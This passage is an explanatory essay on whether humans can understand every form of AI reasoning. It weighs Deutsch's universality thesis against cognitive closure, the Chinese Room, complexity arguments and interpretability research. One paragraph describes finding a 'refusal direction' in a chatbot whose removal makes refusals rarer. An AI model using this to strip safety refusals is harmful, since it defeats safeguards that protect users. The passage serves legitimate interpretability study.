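# Can humans understand every form of reasoning, or could AI reason in ways closed to us?

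## What is being claimed, and what would count as understanding a form of reasoning?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, beat every human champion at chess and Go, and produce mathematical proofs. They learned how to do these things in training rather than from rules written by programmers, and the people who built them often cannot explain how a system reached a particular answer. Computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether patient study and better instruments will let people explain all of these answers or whether some will never be understood.

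The universality thesis holds that humans can, in principle, understand any cognitive function that can be understood at all. A cognitive function is a mental task defined by its inputs and outputs, such as adding two numbers, recognising a face or planning a route. The competing alien-reasoning hypothesis holds that AI systems could reason by principles or concepts that humans cannot grasp.

If "can be understood at all" in the universality thesis meant "can be understood by humans", the thesis would be true by definition. It has content only if it means that a human could understand whatever any possible mind could understand.

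### Which humans, with what help, and by when?

Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, complain that philosophers who write about the limits of the mind conflate several kinds of limit. The limits of an unaided brain differ from those of a brain with writing, mathematics and computers. Nobody could model the Earth's climate in their head, but climate scientists model it with these tools. What one person can understand also differs from what a group can. Probably no single physicist understands every detail behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, but Boudry and his colleagues say the scientific community does. A limit might also make research slower and more expensive without ever stopping it.

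Each claim therefore has stronger and weaker versions. The strongest version of the universality thesis is that one person, without aids, could understand any machine within a working life, which is hard to believe of a large computer program, let alone a mind. The weak version is that humanity as a whole could do so, given its computers, its notations and unlimited time. The weak version of the alien-reasoning hypothesis is that one unaided person cannot follow a machine's reasoning in any useful time, which is easy to believe. The strong version is that no civilisation ever could, whatever its tools.

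The two weak versions are compatible, and probably both are true. The disagreement in principle is between the weak universality thesis and the strong alien-reasoning hypothesis. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) addresses a practical question: whether the people responsible for a system can understand it with the tools they have, soon enough to matter. The essay warns that institutions already delegate judgment to systems whose reasoning they cannot fully examine, which would be a problem even if every such system were intelligible in principle.

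The phrase "with tools" makes understanding harder to define. *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (2026) raises the question of what it means to understand a phenomenon with the help of a tool that cannot itself understand. If the tool is an AI that does understand, it is also unclear how much of that understanding belongs to the person using it.

The physicist David Deutsch is the best-known defender of the universality thesis. He makes the stronger claim of explanatory universality, that people can create and understand any explanation that can be understood. The online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces the main passages. The linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Colin McGinn argue instead for cognitive closure, in which a mind's make-up prevents it from ever grasping certain ideas. The astrophysicist Martin Rees, quoted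 in Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite*, thinks such limits are possible. These writers mostly had nature or consciousness in mind. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

### What there is to understand inside a machine

A large language model is a neural network, a very long calculation arranged in layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds the results and applies a fixed rule to the sum, such as replacing a negative sum with zero. For example, if the inputs are 2 and 3 and the weights are 0.5 and −1, the sum is −2 and the unit outputs 0. This output is called the unit's activation. Large models have billions of weights. The model takes in text and outputs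 a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word.

A training program, rather than a person, sets the network's weights. It gives the network a stretch of text, compares the network's prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over an enormous body of text, and later rounds of training use human instructions and ratings. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that engineers know the training objective exactly, since they wrote it, but the network's procedures for meeting it are learned and not obviously located in any one place. Someone with access to the weights can therefore inspect every multiplication and still not know what procedure the multiplications carry out together.

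To find out, researchers look for representations, the patterns of activity by which a network stands for something. Pierucci and colleagues set two conditions for a representation: the pattern must vary systematically with a regularity across a defined range of contexts, and it must play a reproducible part in the network's computation or output. The second condition matters because a pattern can correlate closely with something people can recognize in the input and still have little effect on what the network does. One of their examples is a direction (a particular weighted mix of activations) associated with a chatbot's refusal to answer. Arditi and colleagues found that removing this direction made refusals much rarer and adding it made them more common.

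Meeting both conditions is enough to locate a representation, but not to interpret it, which means stating in human terms what distinction it encodes. Researchers have both located and interpreted a representation of refusal. The alien-reasoning hypothesis rests on the possibility that they might locate other representations but never be able to interpret them.

### One function, two procedures

In 1982 the computational neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels at which one can study any information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the procedure and representations it uses, and the implementation level covers the physical medium it runs in.

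Most people learn at school to work out 13 × 12 by column multiplication, adding 13 × 2 = 26 and 13 × 10 = 130 to get 156. Another method needs no times tables. You write 13 and 12 side by side, then repeatedly halve the left number, dropping any remainder, and double the right, until the left number reaches 1. You then cross out each line where the left number is even and add up the numbers that remain on the right.

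| Halve | Double | |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 12 | keep |
| 6 | 24 | strike out |
| 3 | 48 | keep |
| 1 | 96 | keep |

The sum 12 + 48 + 96 is again 156. Egyptian scribes of the seventeenth century BC used a closely related method. The two methods are identical at the computational level, since both compute the product of two whole numbers, but they share almost no steps at the algorithmic level. Either can be carried out on paper, on an abacus or in transistors, and that choice belongs to the implementation level.

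Agreement at one level therefore guarantees little about the next. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that networks can come very close to a symbolic system, such as a grammar or arithmetic, without running its rules. Sometimes the mismatch is visible in a network's behavior. McCoy and colleagues predicted from the training objective alone that language models should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. A person counting one by one has no reason to make more mistakes at 29. These numbers do not describe current systems, but they are good evidence that GPT-4 was not counting in the ordinary way, and a fact about its training explains the errors without anyone examining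 the network's internals.

### Four things that pass for understanding

Someone new to the halving-and-doubling method can carry it out by following the instructions, as a child could, without knowing why the even lines are crossed out. They can check the result for 13 and 12 by dividing 156 by 12, even if they haven't seen the procedure. If they have noticed that the method multiplies, they can predict that it will return 153 for 17 and 9. Or they can explain why it works. The number 13 is 8 + 4 + 1, and the odd lines mark exactly which powers of two it contains, so adding the kept lines gives eight twelves, four twelves and one twelve.

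The explanation does more than the other three. It covers numbers nobody has tried, and it lets us predict the effect of a mistake. Leaving the struck line in gives 180, because 12 is then multiplied by 15 instead of 13. The explanation also shows that the two methods are more alike than they look. Column multiplication splits 12 into 10 + 2, doubling splits 13 into powers of two, and both then multiply piece by piece.

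People in this debate often take one of these achievements as proof of another. A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* objects that, given endless time and paper, he could probably work out a value of the Ackermann function, whose outputs grow extremely fast, but that this would have little to do with understanding the result. Prediction is a better sign of understanding. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes it as a test of whether a person has grasped a "machine concept", meaning any property whose value the machine determines, from "the machine refuses to answer" to some superhuman idea in chess. The model teaches the person with examples and quizzes, the person judges new cases, and the score is how often their judgments agree with the model's. This test has the advantage of being measurable, but a person might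 pass it on trained instinct without being able to say what they are responding to. People can also fail to predict something they can fully explain. Physicists know the equations of a double pendulum but cannot predict its position a few minutes ahead.

The universality thesis is true only if people can explain every form of reasoning. Computational universality is the ability to carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory, and whether it also guarantees the ability to explain those computations is disputed. The strong alien-reasoning hypothesis is true only if there is some form of reasoning that people could never explain. It could be true even if people could run the procedure by hand, verify its results and predict its behaviour. The fact that nobody has yet explained a given network is only weak evidence for it.

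An explanation can be fluent but wrong, as *Automation Without Understanding* warns about models that justify their decisions in good English. It can also be valid but describe a different method from the one the machine used. If a machine multiplied by doubling, a correct lesson in column multiplication would explain the answer but not how the machine reached it.

The other confusion is to assume that understanding something requires a mental picture of it. Mathematicians can count the edges and corners of a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, and derive its symmetries, though probably none of them can picture one. Boudry and colleagues call the ability to work with such an object representational access, and the ability to picture it imaginative understanding. Physicists can likewise make very accurate predictions with quantum mechanics while having little intuitive grasp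 of it. If "humans cannot grasp it" only means that humans cannot picture it, then physics has contained such ideas for a century, and the hypothesis that AI could reason in ways closed to us is far less startling than it sounds.

### What "alien" could mean

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, brought the word "alien" to a wide audience in his essay *An Alien Mind* (2026). Pierucci and colleagues take him to be describing the origin of AI systems and their uneven abilities. They distinguish this sense from alien goals, which people might still describe in ordinary terms, and from ideas that human researchers were unlikely to think of but can follow once someone states them. None of these senses requires a thought that humans cannot think. The word can have four further meanings when it describes reasoning itself.

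The machine may use a different procedure from ours. Multiplying by repeated doubling is alien in this sense to someone who was taught to multiply in columns, but they can learn it in ten minutes.

An AI's reasoning may differ from ours in scale, with steps that are each ordinary but too numerous for a person to follow. Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, wonders what a brain of 100 trillion neurons could do and whether people could even imagine understanding it. Scale clearly prevents understanding in practice. Whether it also does in principle depends on how much we let extra time, memory and tools make up for human limits.

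Or the machine may use different concepts, the possibility that concerns Pierucci and colleagues. They write M for all the distinctions a model represents and uses, and H for those in M that people can adequately relate to human concepts. They call anything in M but not in H a xeno-representation, and argue that such representations are possible, but treat their presence in actual models as an open empirical question. This definition depends on what counts as a human concept, and human concepts change. Nobody in 1600 had the concept of an electric field. Russian speakers must distinguish two blues, *goluboy* and *siniy*, for which English has no everyday pair of words, but an English speaker can learn the difference. A representation that fits no present concept may be explained in textbooks thirty years from now. Only a representation that no future concept could fit would support the strong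 alien-reasoning hypothesis, and experiments that test only present concepts can't establish that no future concept will fit.

Finally, there may be no compact description to find. A toy network of ten units, each either on or off, has 1,024 possible states. A yes-or-no distinction among them is a choice of which states count as "yes", so there are 2^1,024 possible distinctions, a number with 309 digits. Recording whether each state is a "yes" takes 1,024 bits. Other notations seldom shorten this much, because there are fewer than 2^1,015 strings of 1,014 bits or fewer. In any notation, then, fewer than one distinction in 500 has a description that saves at least ten bits. Pierucci and colleagues make a similar argument, using Cantor's theorem for an idealised network with infinitely many states and description length for real, finite ones.

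They also grant that most of these distinctions are arbitrary and that no network uses them. The distinctions a trained network does use already have a finite description, which consists of the network's weights and instructions for reading off the relevant activity. Nobody knows how often a much shorter description exists. If some machine skill had none, humans could not explain it, but perhaps no other mind could either, including the machine's own. Both claims could then be true, because the universality thesis covers only what some mind could understand. For such a skill to count against universality, one would have to show that a mind with a larger memory could take in the network's billions of weights as a single idea, and that people, with all their tools, could not.

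## Does the ability to run any computation bring the ability to understand it?

The main theoretical argument for the universality thesis starts from arithmetic done by hand. In 1936, when a "computer" was still a person who did calculations for a living, the British mathematician Alan Turing worked out in "On Computable Numbers" what such a person could calculate by following rules, with unlimited paper and time.

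### Turing's clerk

Turing imagined the clerk writing on squared paper and taking in only a few squares at a glance. The set of symbols is finite, because if there were infinitely many, some would look too alike to tell apart. The clerk is also always in one of a finite number of "states of mind". The current state and the symbols in view determine the next step, which can be to change a symbol, look at a nearby square, or enter a new state. Turing then arranged the squares in a single row, called a tape, and pointed out that a machine, now known as a Turing machine, could do the same work.

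A very small machine can add 1 to a binary number. It starts at the right-hand end. If the square holds a 1, the machine writes 0, moves one square left and checks again. If the square holds a 0 or is blank, it writes 1 and stops. Given 1011 (eleven), it turns the two rightmost 1s into 0s and the next 0 into a 1, leaving 1100 (twelve).

A clerk can also write those rules on the tape as symbols. Turing described one fixed machine that reads any other machine's rules from its tape and applies them to the data written alongside. Anyone who can follow this universal machine's rules can therefore run any program. In 1996 the mathematician Yurii Rogozhin published a universal machine with only four states and six symbols, so it needs at most 24 rules.

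According to the Church-Turing thesis, Turing machines can carry out every calculation that a person could do by following explicit rules without insight. The thesis has no proof, because "following rules without insight" is not a mathematical term. The evidence for it is that Turing, the logician Alonzo Church and others defined computation in very different ways in the 1930s, and all their definitions turned out to cover the same functions.

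People often read more into the Church-Turing thesis than it contains. It allows unlimited time and paper, and it leaves open whether the brain is a Turing machine. It also has nothing to do with understanding, since Turing designed the clerk's job to require none.

### From computing anything to explaining anything

Deutsch builds on this in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). His argument runs roughly as follows.

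1. Every mind is a physical system, and a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. This is a stronger, physical version of the Church-Turing thesis, which Deutsch himself proposed in 1985.
2. A person with pencil and paper can do whatever a universal computer does. No other mind, then, carries out a computation that lies outside the human repertoire.
3. The only differences left are speed and memory, and people can make up for those with computers, just as they have long made up for them with pencil and paper.
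4. If something were still beyond us after that, our failing would have to be one of kind. Deutsch regards this as equivalent to claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which he compares to believing in the supernatural.
5. People can therefore understand anything that can be understood. An AI might think faster than we do and hold more in mind, but there can be no such thing as a superhuman mind as such.

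The weak point in the argument is the move from running a computation to explaining it. A laptop is a universal computer, if we ignore its finite memory, but while it is locked into a calculator program it can only do arithmetic. Rogozhin's machine is also universal, and nobody supposes that it explains anything. Deutsch agrees that ordinary computers are computationally universal and that no program was an explainer when he wrote. Explanatory universality would therefore have to be a property of the particular program a human mind runs, and the universality of the hardware doesn't establish that the program has it.

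Deutsch has two further arguments for it. He observes that systems built for a limited purpose often become universal through a small change. Roman numerals need new symbols for ever larger numbers, whereas ten digits and place value are enough to write every whole number. He believes human thought made a similar jump. Our ancestors evolved to deal with food, weather and one another, and we can now explain what happens inside stars.

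This makes explanatory universality plausible but falls well short of proving it. We know that place-value notation is universal because we can say exactly what a whole number is and show how to write each one, but nobody has an exact definition of "every possible explanation". A method can also have unlimited reach without being universal. With a ruler and compass you can construct infinitely many figures, but you can't divide every angle into three equal parts. Geometers could hope to find a way for two thousand years, until Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that none exists.

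Deutsch also argues that to call part of reality beyond human understanding is to appeal to the supernatural. If only superhumans could make sense of that part, he says, it would still affect the part we live in, so our explanations of familiar things would fail too, and we would be back to explaining winter by the moods of the gods. This is a good reply to anyone who uses "it's beyond us" as a reason to stop looking, but as a proof it is circular. An explanation that only a superhuman could follow might still be natural. "We cannot explain it" implies "it has no explanation" only if people can explain everything that has an explanation, which is the point in dispute.

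Critics also object that a computer runs programs somebody else supplies, while an explainer has to create something new. For example, nobody in 1600 could have given a clerk the rules for calculating electric fields. Deutsch accepts much of this, and he gives a chatbot no credit for clever lines that its programmers wrote. But he replies that brains create explanations by guessing and then criticising the guesses, and that since brains are physical, some program does this too. Evolution gave people that program, which produces explanations that nobody supplied.

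The reply counters the idea that creativity lies outside computation, but it doesn't settle how far human creativity reaches. Producing the right explanation is in one sense the easy part. A clerk with unlimited time could write out every possible text, including every explanation that can be put into words, but would still have to recognise the right one and understand it.

### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

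Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis had a version of this argument in public in December 2025. LeCun, who was then leaving his post as head of AI research at Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that humans are highly specialised and only seem general to themselves. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reproduces the exchange.

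Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he wrote that, in theory, an architecture like the brain's can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. He called both human brains and large AI models "approximate Turing Machines". LeCun used chess as an example of human limits, because playing well requires following a branching tree of moves and replies, and people lack the memory and speed to do that. Hassabis instead marvelled that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess and airliners.

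LeCun replied that he and Hassabis disagreed mostly about words, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*. He conceded that the brain is Turing complete in theory, meaning that it can run any computation, but said that it runs most computations very inefficiently. He added that it can represent only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible functions.

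Two months later LeCun and three co-authors set the case out at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They distinguish two reasons for calling people general, that an ordinary educated adult can do many different things and that people can train themselves to do almost anything. They think both are circular, because "many things" and "anything" mean the things humans do. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player in history, is good only by human standards, and it isn't hard to write a program that beats him. They concede less about Turing completeness than LeCun had in December, calling it "far from an obvious fact". They say it would be irrelevant even if true, because real people have finite time, memory and attention.

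Their evidence is about what people can do, which can be very different from what people can understand, as the chess example shows. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined around 200 million positions a second. Nobody could do that in their head. But engineers wrote its search procedure, and a student can learn how it works in an afternoon. The machine tries each move, then each reply, and assumes that both sides will choose what is best for them. If it is easy to write a program that outplays Carlsen, then humans can easily write one. Deep Blue doesn't show that Hassabis is right either, since later chess engines judge positions with trained neural networks, and nobody wrote the rules those networks follow.

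### How many functions can a brain hold?

We can make LeCun's remark about the fraction of possible functions exact by considering a task with a yes-or-no answer whose input is a string of n bits, each 0 or 1. There are 2^n possible inputs. A function assigns yes or no to every input, so there are 2^(2^n) possible functions, as with the ten-unit toy network.

| Input bits | Possible inputs | Possible yes-or-no functions |
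|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2^1,024 |
| 50 | about 1.13 × 10^15 | 2^(1.13 × 10^15) |

LeCun often uses the example of vision, where about a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain, but 50 bits are enough to make the point. Suppose the brain has 10^14 synapses, the connections between its cells, and each stores ten bits. The brain then stores 10^15 bits, which can be arranged in at most 2^(10^15) ways. If each arrangement picks out one function, the brain can single out at most one 50-bit function in every 2^(1.26 × 10^14), a number with about 38 trillion digits.

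The arithmetic is right, and the exact figure for the brain's memory hardly matters. But the same bound applies to every finite machine. A memory a million times larger than the brain's raises the limit only from 50 bits to 70. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that all the matter and radiation in the observable universe could hold about 10^90 bits. A computer of that size could not specify most of the ways of sorting black-and-white pictures of 18 by 18 pixels into two groups. If this makes humans specialised, it makes every possible AI specialised too, and Hassabis could accept all of it without giving up his claim.

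Most of the functions that the brain misses are also patternless, like most of the toy network's distinctions. The patternless ones contain nothing to understand, so they do not count against the universality thesis. "Is this 50-bit number prime?" is one of the rare exceptions, because a single sentence determines all 1.13 × 10^15 answers.

The counting argument shows that a learner has to favour some functions over others (the no-free-lunch theorems are a related result), and it would be surprising if humans happened to favour all the ones that matter. The argument doesn't settle whether humans could still come to understand the others with effort, and it can't be used to estimate how many trained networks compute something that has structure but no short description.

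### Running a language model by hand

Suppose the clerk tries to run a modern language model on paper, and the model has 10^11 weights, all of which are used to produce each token. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition, so a single token takes about 2 × 10^11 operations. At one operation a second, without stopping, the clerk would need about 6,300 years to produce one token and more than three million years to produce a 500-token answer. The clerk would also need a written copy of the weights, which at a thousand to a sheet would make a stack of paper about ten kilometres high.

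A million clerks sharing the work would be much faster. If they never made a mistake and lost no time passing papers around, they could produce a token in a little over two days and the whole answer in about three years. So the task is absurd but possible in principle. That leaves the question of what the clerks would know when they finished.

The philosopher John Searle argued in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980) that running a program is never enough for understanding. He imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in slips of Chinese writing, a language he doesn't know, and he follows the rules to choose which Chinese symbols to pass back. The rules are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle reasoned that since he does everything a computer running the program would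 do, the computer wouldn't understand Chinese just by running it either.

The question is whether a system that only computes, and that could keep up ordinary written conversation on any subject for a lifetime, would thereby understand what it was saying. He did not deny that computers can do impressive things or that they are useful for modelling the mind, as the French-language course text *DIC/ISC/CRIA Seminar in Cognitive Informatics* notes.

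The most common answer is the systems reply, which holds that the whole system of man, rule book and paper understands Chinese, and the man is only one part of it. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply say that the man's head would then contain two minds, and that we can't learn about the second by questioning the man in English. Other critics would put the program in a robot with cameras and hands, so that its symbols are connected to things. Searle answered that the camera signals would be just more symbols to the man in the room. A third suggestion is that the program should imitate the brain of a Chinese speaker, neuron by neuron. In response, Searle imagined the man opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes laid out like those neurons, and denied that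 either the man or the pipes understood anything.

Philosophers still disagree about whether the room as a whole understands Chinese. That hardly matters for the universality thesis, because both sides of the main dispute agree that the man doesn't. Defenders of the systems reply attribute the understanding to the whole system instead. If an AI had a concept that people lack, a clerk who ran the AI by hand would be in the man's position. The clerk's written calculations might involve the concept without the clerk ever having it.

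Deutsch thinks that clerks could understand a program by finding an explanation of it. He doesn't claim that running it is enough. The man in the room could also look for an explanation, by studying the rule book instead of obeying it. He could look for shapes that tend to occur together, or change a rule to see which replies change. He might learn some Chinese that way, but he would be relying on his ability to find explanations. His ability to execute any program would have given him only the material to work on.

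### When the cost of a computation matters

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Quantum Computing since Democritus* (2013), complains that the Chinese Room gets much of its force from leaving out the numbers involved. We picture a man with some slips of paper, and it seems silly to say that he and the slips understand Chinese. Aaronson suggests that a rule book capable of real conversation might be the size of the Earth, with robots searching its pages at close to the speed of light. It is much less obvious that such a system understands nothing.

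Philosophers have tended to ask whether a problem can be computed at all and to leave engineers to ask how much work that takes. In "Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity" (2011), Scott Aaronson argues that this overlooks a difference almost as deep as the one between possible and impossible. For some problems, the work grows slowly with the size of the problem. Multiplying numbers with twice as many digits by hand, for example, takes about four times as much work. For other problems, the work grows exponentially. If the only way to open a lock with two-position switches is to try every setting, each extra switch doubles the work, and 300 switches have about 2 × 10^90 settings.

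One of Aaronson's examples concerns what it means to know something. When he wrote the essay, the largest known prime was 2^43,112,609 − 1, which has almost 13 million digits. Euclid proved that there is always a larger prime, and anybody can describe a procedure that would find the next one by testing each number in turn. Yet no one would have said that they knew the next prime. For Aaronson, the difference between knowing an answer and having a procedure that would eventually give it has to do with how efficient the procedure is.

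Another example comes from the philosopher Ned Block. There are finitely many possible conversations up to any given length, so in theory a machine could converse competently by looking up a prepared reply to the conversation so far. Most people feel that such a machine would understand nothing. But the table of replies grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, and a table for a few minutes of talk would not fit in the observable universe. A program that does the same job and fits on a computer has to exploit regularities in language and in the world, which is at least closer to what we mean by understanding.

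This is a problem for Deutsch's claim that only speed and memory separate us from other minds, and that tools can supply both. But neither our tools nor an AI could carry out 10^90 steps. A machine a trillion times faster than ours could handle only 40 more switches in the same time. Goldfeder and colleagues note that planning, a large part of what people mean by intelligence, becomes intractable in the worst case, and that specialised systems avoid this by exploiting the structure of the problems that arise in practice. An AI that solved a problem too large for exhaustive search would have to have found such structure. People could then look for it too, though if the shortcut was a network of 10^11 weights, they might find it hard to describe.

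### Yampolskiy's argument for incomprehensibility

Some researchers think theoretical arguments already support the alien-reasoning hypothesis. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) presents what he calls two impossibility results. The first is that for some decisions of an advanced AI, no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. The second is that no human can completely understand a completely accurate explanation of certain decisions.

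He illustrates this with a network that approves or refuses mortgages based on a hundred facts about each applicant. If the bank hands over all hundred facts and all the weights, the applicant learns nothing useful. If it names only the two most important facts, the explanation is inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and might have changed the result. Similarly, he argues that if a network were rewritten as a gigantic tree of "if" statements, people could read each line and still not understand the whole.

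This is a real problem for the applicant, since the facts left out may have decided the case. But no explanation in science is completely accurate. The usual explanation of the tides, by the pull of the Moon and the Sun, leaves out the shape of every harbour, and nobody concludes that tides are incomprehensible. A short explanation can also come with a measure of its error, such as how often the two main facts alone would have led to a different decision.

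Yampolskiy then treats explanation as compression, so a useful explanation must be shorter than the full model without losing anything that matters. There are too few short strings to give every decision its own, so he infers that some decisions have no such explanation. His argument has the same gap as the similar counting argument by Pierucci and colleagues, because it doesn't show that any decision of a real AI is among the incompressible ones. It also doesn't separate people from machines, since Yampolskiy says that another AI asking for an explanation would face the same problem.

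He also cites his earlier argument that there must be minds with many more possible states than a human mind has, and that no human could ever fully understand such minds. The argument fails because understanding a system doesn't require a separate mental state for each of its states. For example, a mechanical counter with 100 number wheels has 10^100 states, and a child who has grasped how one wheel turns the next understands all of them.

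Gödel's incompleteness theorem doesn't show that some AI decisions are unexplainable either. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some truths about numbers unprovable. Yampolskiy maps an AI's decisions onto statements about numbers and explanations onto proofs, and infers that some decisions have no explanation. He admits that the mapping need not preserve what the decisions are about. Also, explaining why a machine reached a decision doesn't require proving that the decision was right. The record of the machine's computation shows how it reached the decision, even if the record is too long to be useful.

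Yampolskiy's most interesting comparison is with simple machines. A machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory can't check whether brackets match when they nest to any depth, because it can count only up to some limit. A slightly richer machine that can keep a pile of notes does this easily. Yampolskiy thinks people will be like the first machine and a superintelligence like the second, but he grants that the difference holds only in practice, and that with infinite time both would belong to the same class. This concession matters even in his own example, because someone who gets lost after a few levels of brackets when reading in their head can keep a tally with a pencil and check a thousand.

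## Could some ideas be closed to human minds, as algebra is to dogs?

A dog that cannot do algebra is not short of time or paper. However patient its teacher, it will never form the idea of an unknown number. Some philosophers think that humans stand in the same position towards certain truths, and that biology gives us reason to expect it. They include Chomsky, Fodor and McGinn, and Boudry (2017), in *Are there "mysteries" that will forever baffle us?*, uses their common nickname, the New Mysterians. Their argument runs:

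1. A mind is the work of a brain, and brains evolved, just as livers and wings did.
2. Every other animal's mind has permanent limits. Rats never learn trigonometry, and no armadillo does arithmetic.
3. Human brains came out of the same process, which rewarded survival and reproduction rather than an understanding of the universe.
4. There are therefore probably truths that human minds can never grasp.

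This is an argument from analogy, so its premises could all be true and its conclusion false. *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure* (Demircioglu, 2016) defends the argument but claims only that it makes closure plausible. The paper compares it with the philosopher Thomas Reid's argument that other planets might have life because, like Earth, they get light from the sun and some have moons. Reid's argument gives a reason to take the idea seriously, but those planets could still differ from Earth in the ways that matter for life. Critics of the closure argument think that people differ from dogs in the ways that matter for understanding.

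### Where the limits might come from

Chomsky, in *Reflections on Language* (1975), distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve even if nobody has yet, from mysteries, which they are not equipped to solve. He thinks children learn to speak so quickly because they are born with expectations about what a grammar can be like, and that the same expectations would stop them from picking up a language built on other principles. By analogy, he suspects that whatever makes us good at forming theories in some sciences makes us bad at it in others.

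However, an idea closed to one mental faculty may still be open to the whole mind. In 2003 Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught German speakers real rules of Italian or Japanese grammar alongside invented ones that no human language follows, such as always putting "not" after the third word. People learned both kinds, but activity in Broca's area, a brain region important for language, rose with their skill only for the real rules, so they probably learned the invented ones as they would learn a puzzle.

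In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor called closure epistemic boundedness. He argued that any psychology must assume the mind has some built-in structure, and that any such structure will put some beliefs out of reach. But a definite structure need not impose narrow limits. Rogozhin's universal machine has at most 24 rules, yet it can compute every function that any computer can. Fodor would need to show that the mind's structure does impose narrow limits.

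McGinn defined closure more exactly in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot let it understand that property or theory. The closure is relative if some other kind of mind could understand it, and absolute if none could. Only relative closure would refute the universality thesis, because the thesis covers only what some possible mind can understand.

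McGinn's own candidate is the property of the brain that explains consciousness. He is sure that it exists and is no more miraculous than whatever makes the liver produce bile, but he thinks we can't grasp it. Looking inward shows us pains and colours, but not how they depend on the brain. Looking at a brain shows us only things laid out in space, and he can't conceive of any spatial arrangement that would explain why somebody is in pain. Scientists do infer things they can't see, but McGinn thinks they form concepts of those things by extending what they can see. We form the concept of a molecule, for instance, by imagining an ordinary body made very small. Extending what we see in a brain would only give us more physical properties of the same general sort.

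McGinn doesn't think the missing theory is complicated. It may well be simpler than a theory of language. He writes that bigger frontal lobes would not help our descendants find it if they still formed their concepts from perception and introspection. More speed and more paper would not help either, so this kind of closure threatens Deutsch's argument more seriously than the size of a calculation does. McGinn also rejects Deutsch's idea that believing in such limits means believing in the supernatural. In *Mysterianism Revisited*, a later piece, he describes these as mysteries of nature and adds that a thing can exist without being knowable.

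### A theory that never feels right

In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) argue that McGinn confuses being unable to find the true theory of something (representational closure) with having that theory but never feeling that it makes sense (psychological closure). That feeling is a poor guide to whether a theory is true. A true theory can fail to make sense to us, and astronomers found Ptolemy's false system, in which the Sun circles the Earth, easy to grasp.

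Their test case for a true theory that feels wrong is quantum superposition, often described as a particle being in two places at once. Quantum mechanics gives each possible outcome a number called an amplitude, whose square is the probability of that outcome. If the amplitudes for finding a particle on the left and on the right are 0.6 and 0.8, the probabilities are 0.36 and 0.64. Amplitudes can also be negative. If a particle can reach a spot by two routes, with amplitudes of 0.5 and −0.5, the amplitudes add up to zero and the particle is never found there. A student can learn to do these sums, and experiments support the theory, but it is hard to picture how adding a second route to a spot can stop a particle from reaching it.

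Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn is only reporting a psychological difficulty of this sort when he writes, in a 1993 book, that "the head spins in theoretical disarray" over consciousness. Arias Domínguez (2019) similarly complains in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta* that McGinn offers an intuition rather than an argument.

These criticisms fit the 1993 passage better than the 1989 paper, where McGinn also argues from the way we form concepts. Quantum mechanics is evidence against that argument too. Physicists took the idea of an amplitude from mathematics, not from picturing a very small version of something we can see, and McGinn himself allows that mathematical concepts seem to owe nothing to perception or introspection. He could answer that physicists needed amplitudes to explain marks on a screen, whereas nothing we observe in a brain requires us to bring in consciousness. This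 might save his claim about consciousness, but the answer would not extend to a machine's reasoning. If a machine uses a concept to solve problems, the concept affects what the machine does, so people have something to observe and explain.

John Horgan, in Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, instead takes quantum mechanics as evidence that science is already running into our cognitive limits. He argues that physicists accepted the theory because it works, not because it makes sense. Deutsch thinks it makes perfect sense if every possible outcome happens in some universe, but Horgan points out that few physicists find this convincing. If understanding requires an explanation as well as good predictions, it is debatable whether anyone fully understands quantum mechanics, and Vlerick and Boudry's best case is less secure than they suggest.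 They also grant in a footnote that they have not shown the human mind to be free of closure. No example from existing science could show that, because somebody has already found every theory we can cite.

### Questions we can ask but not answer

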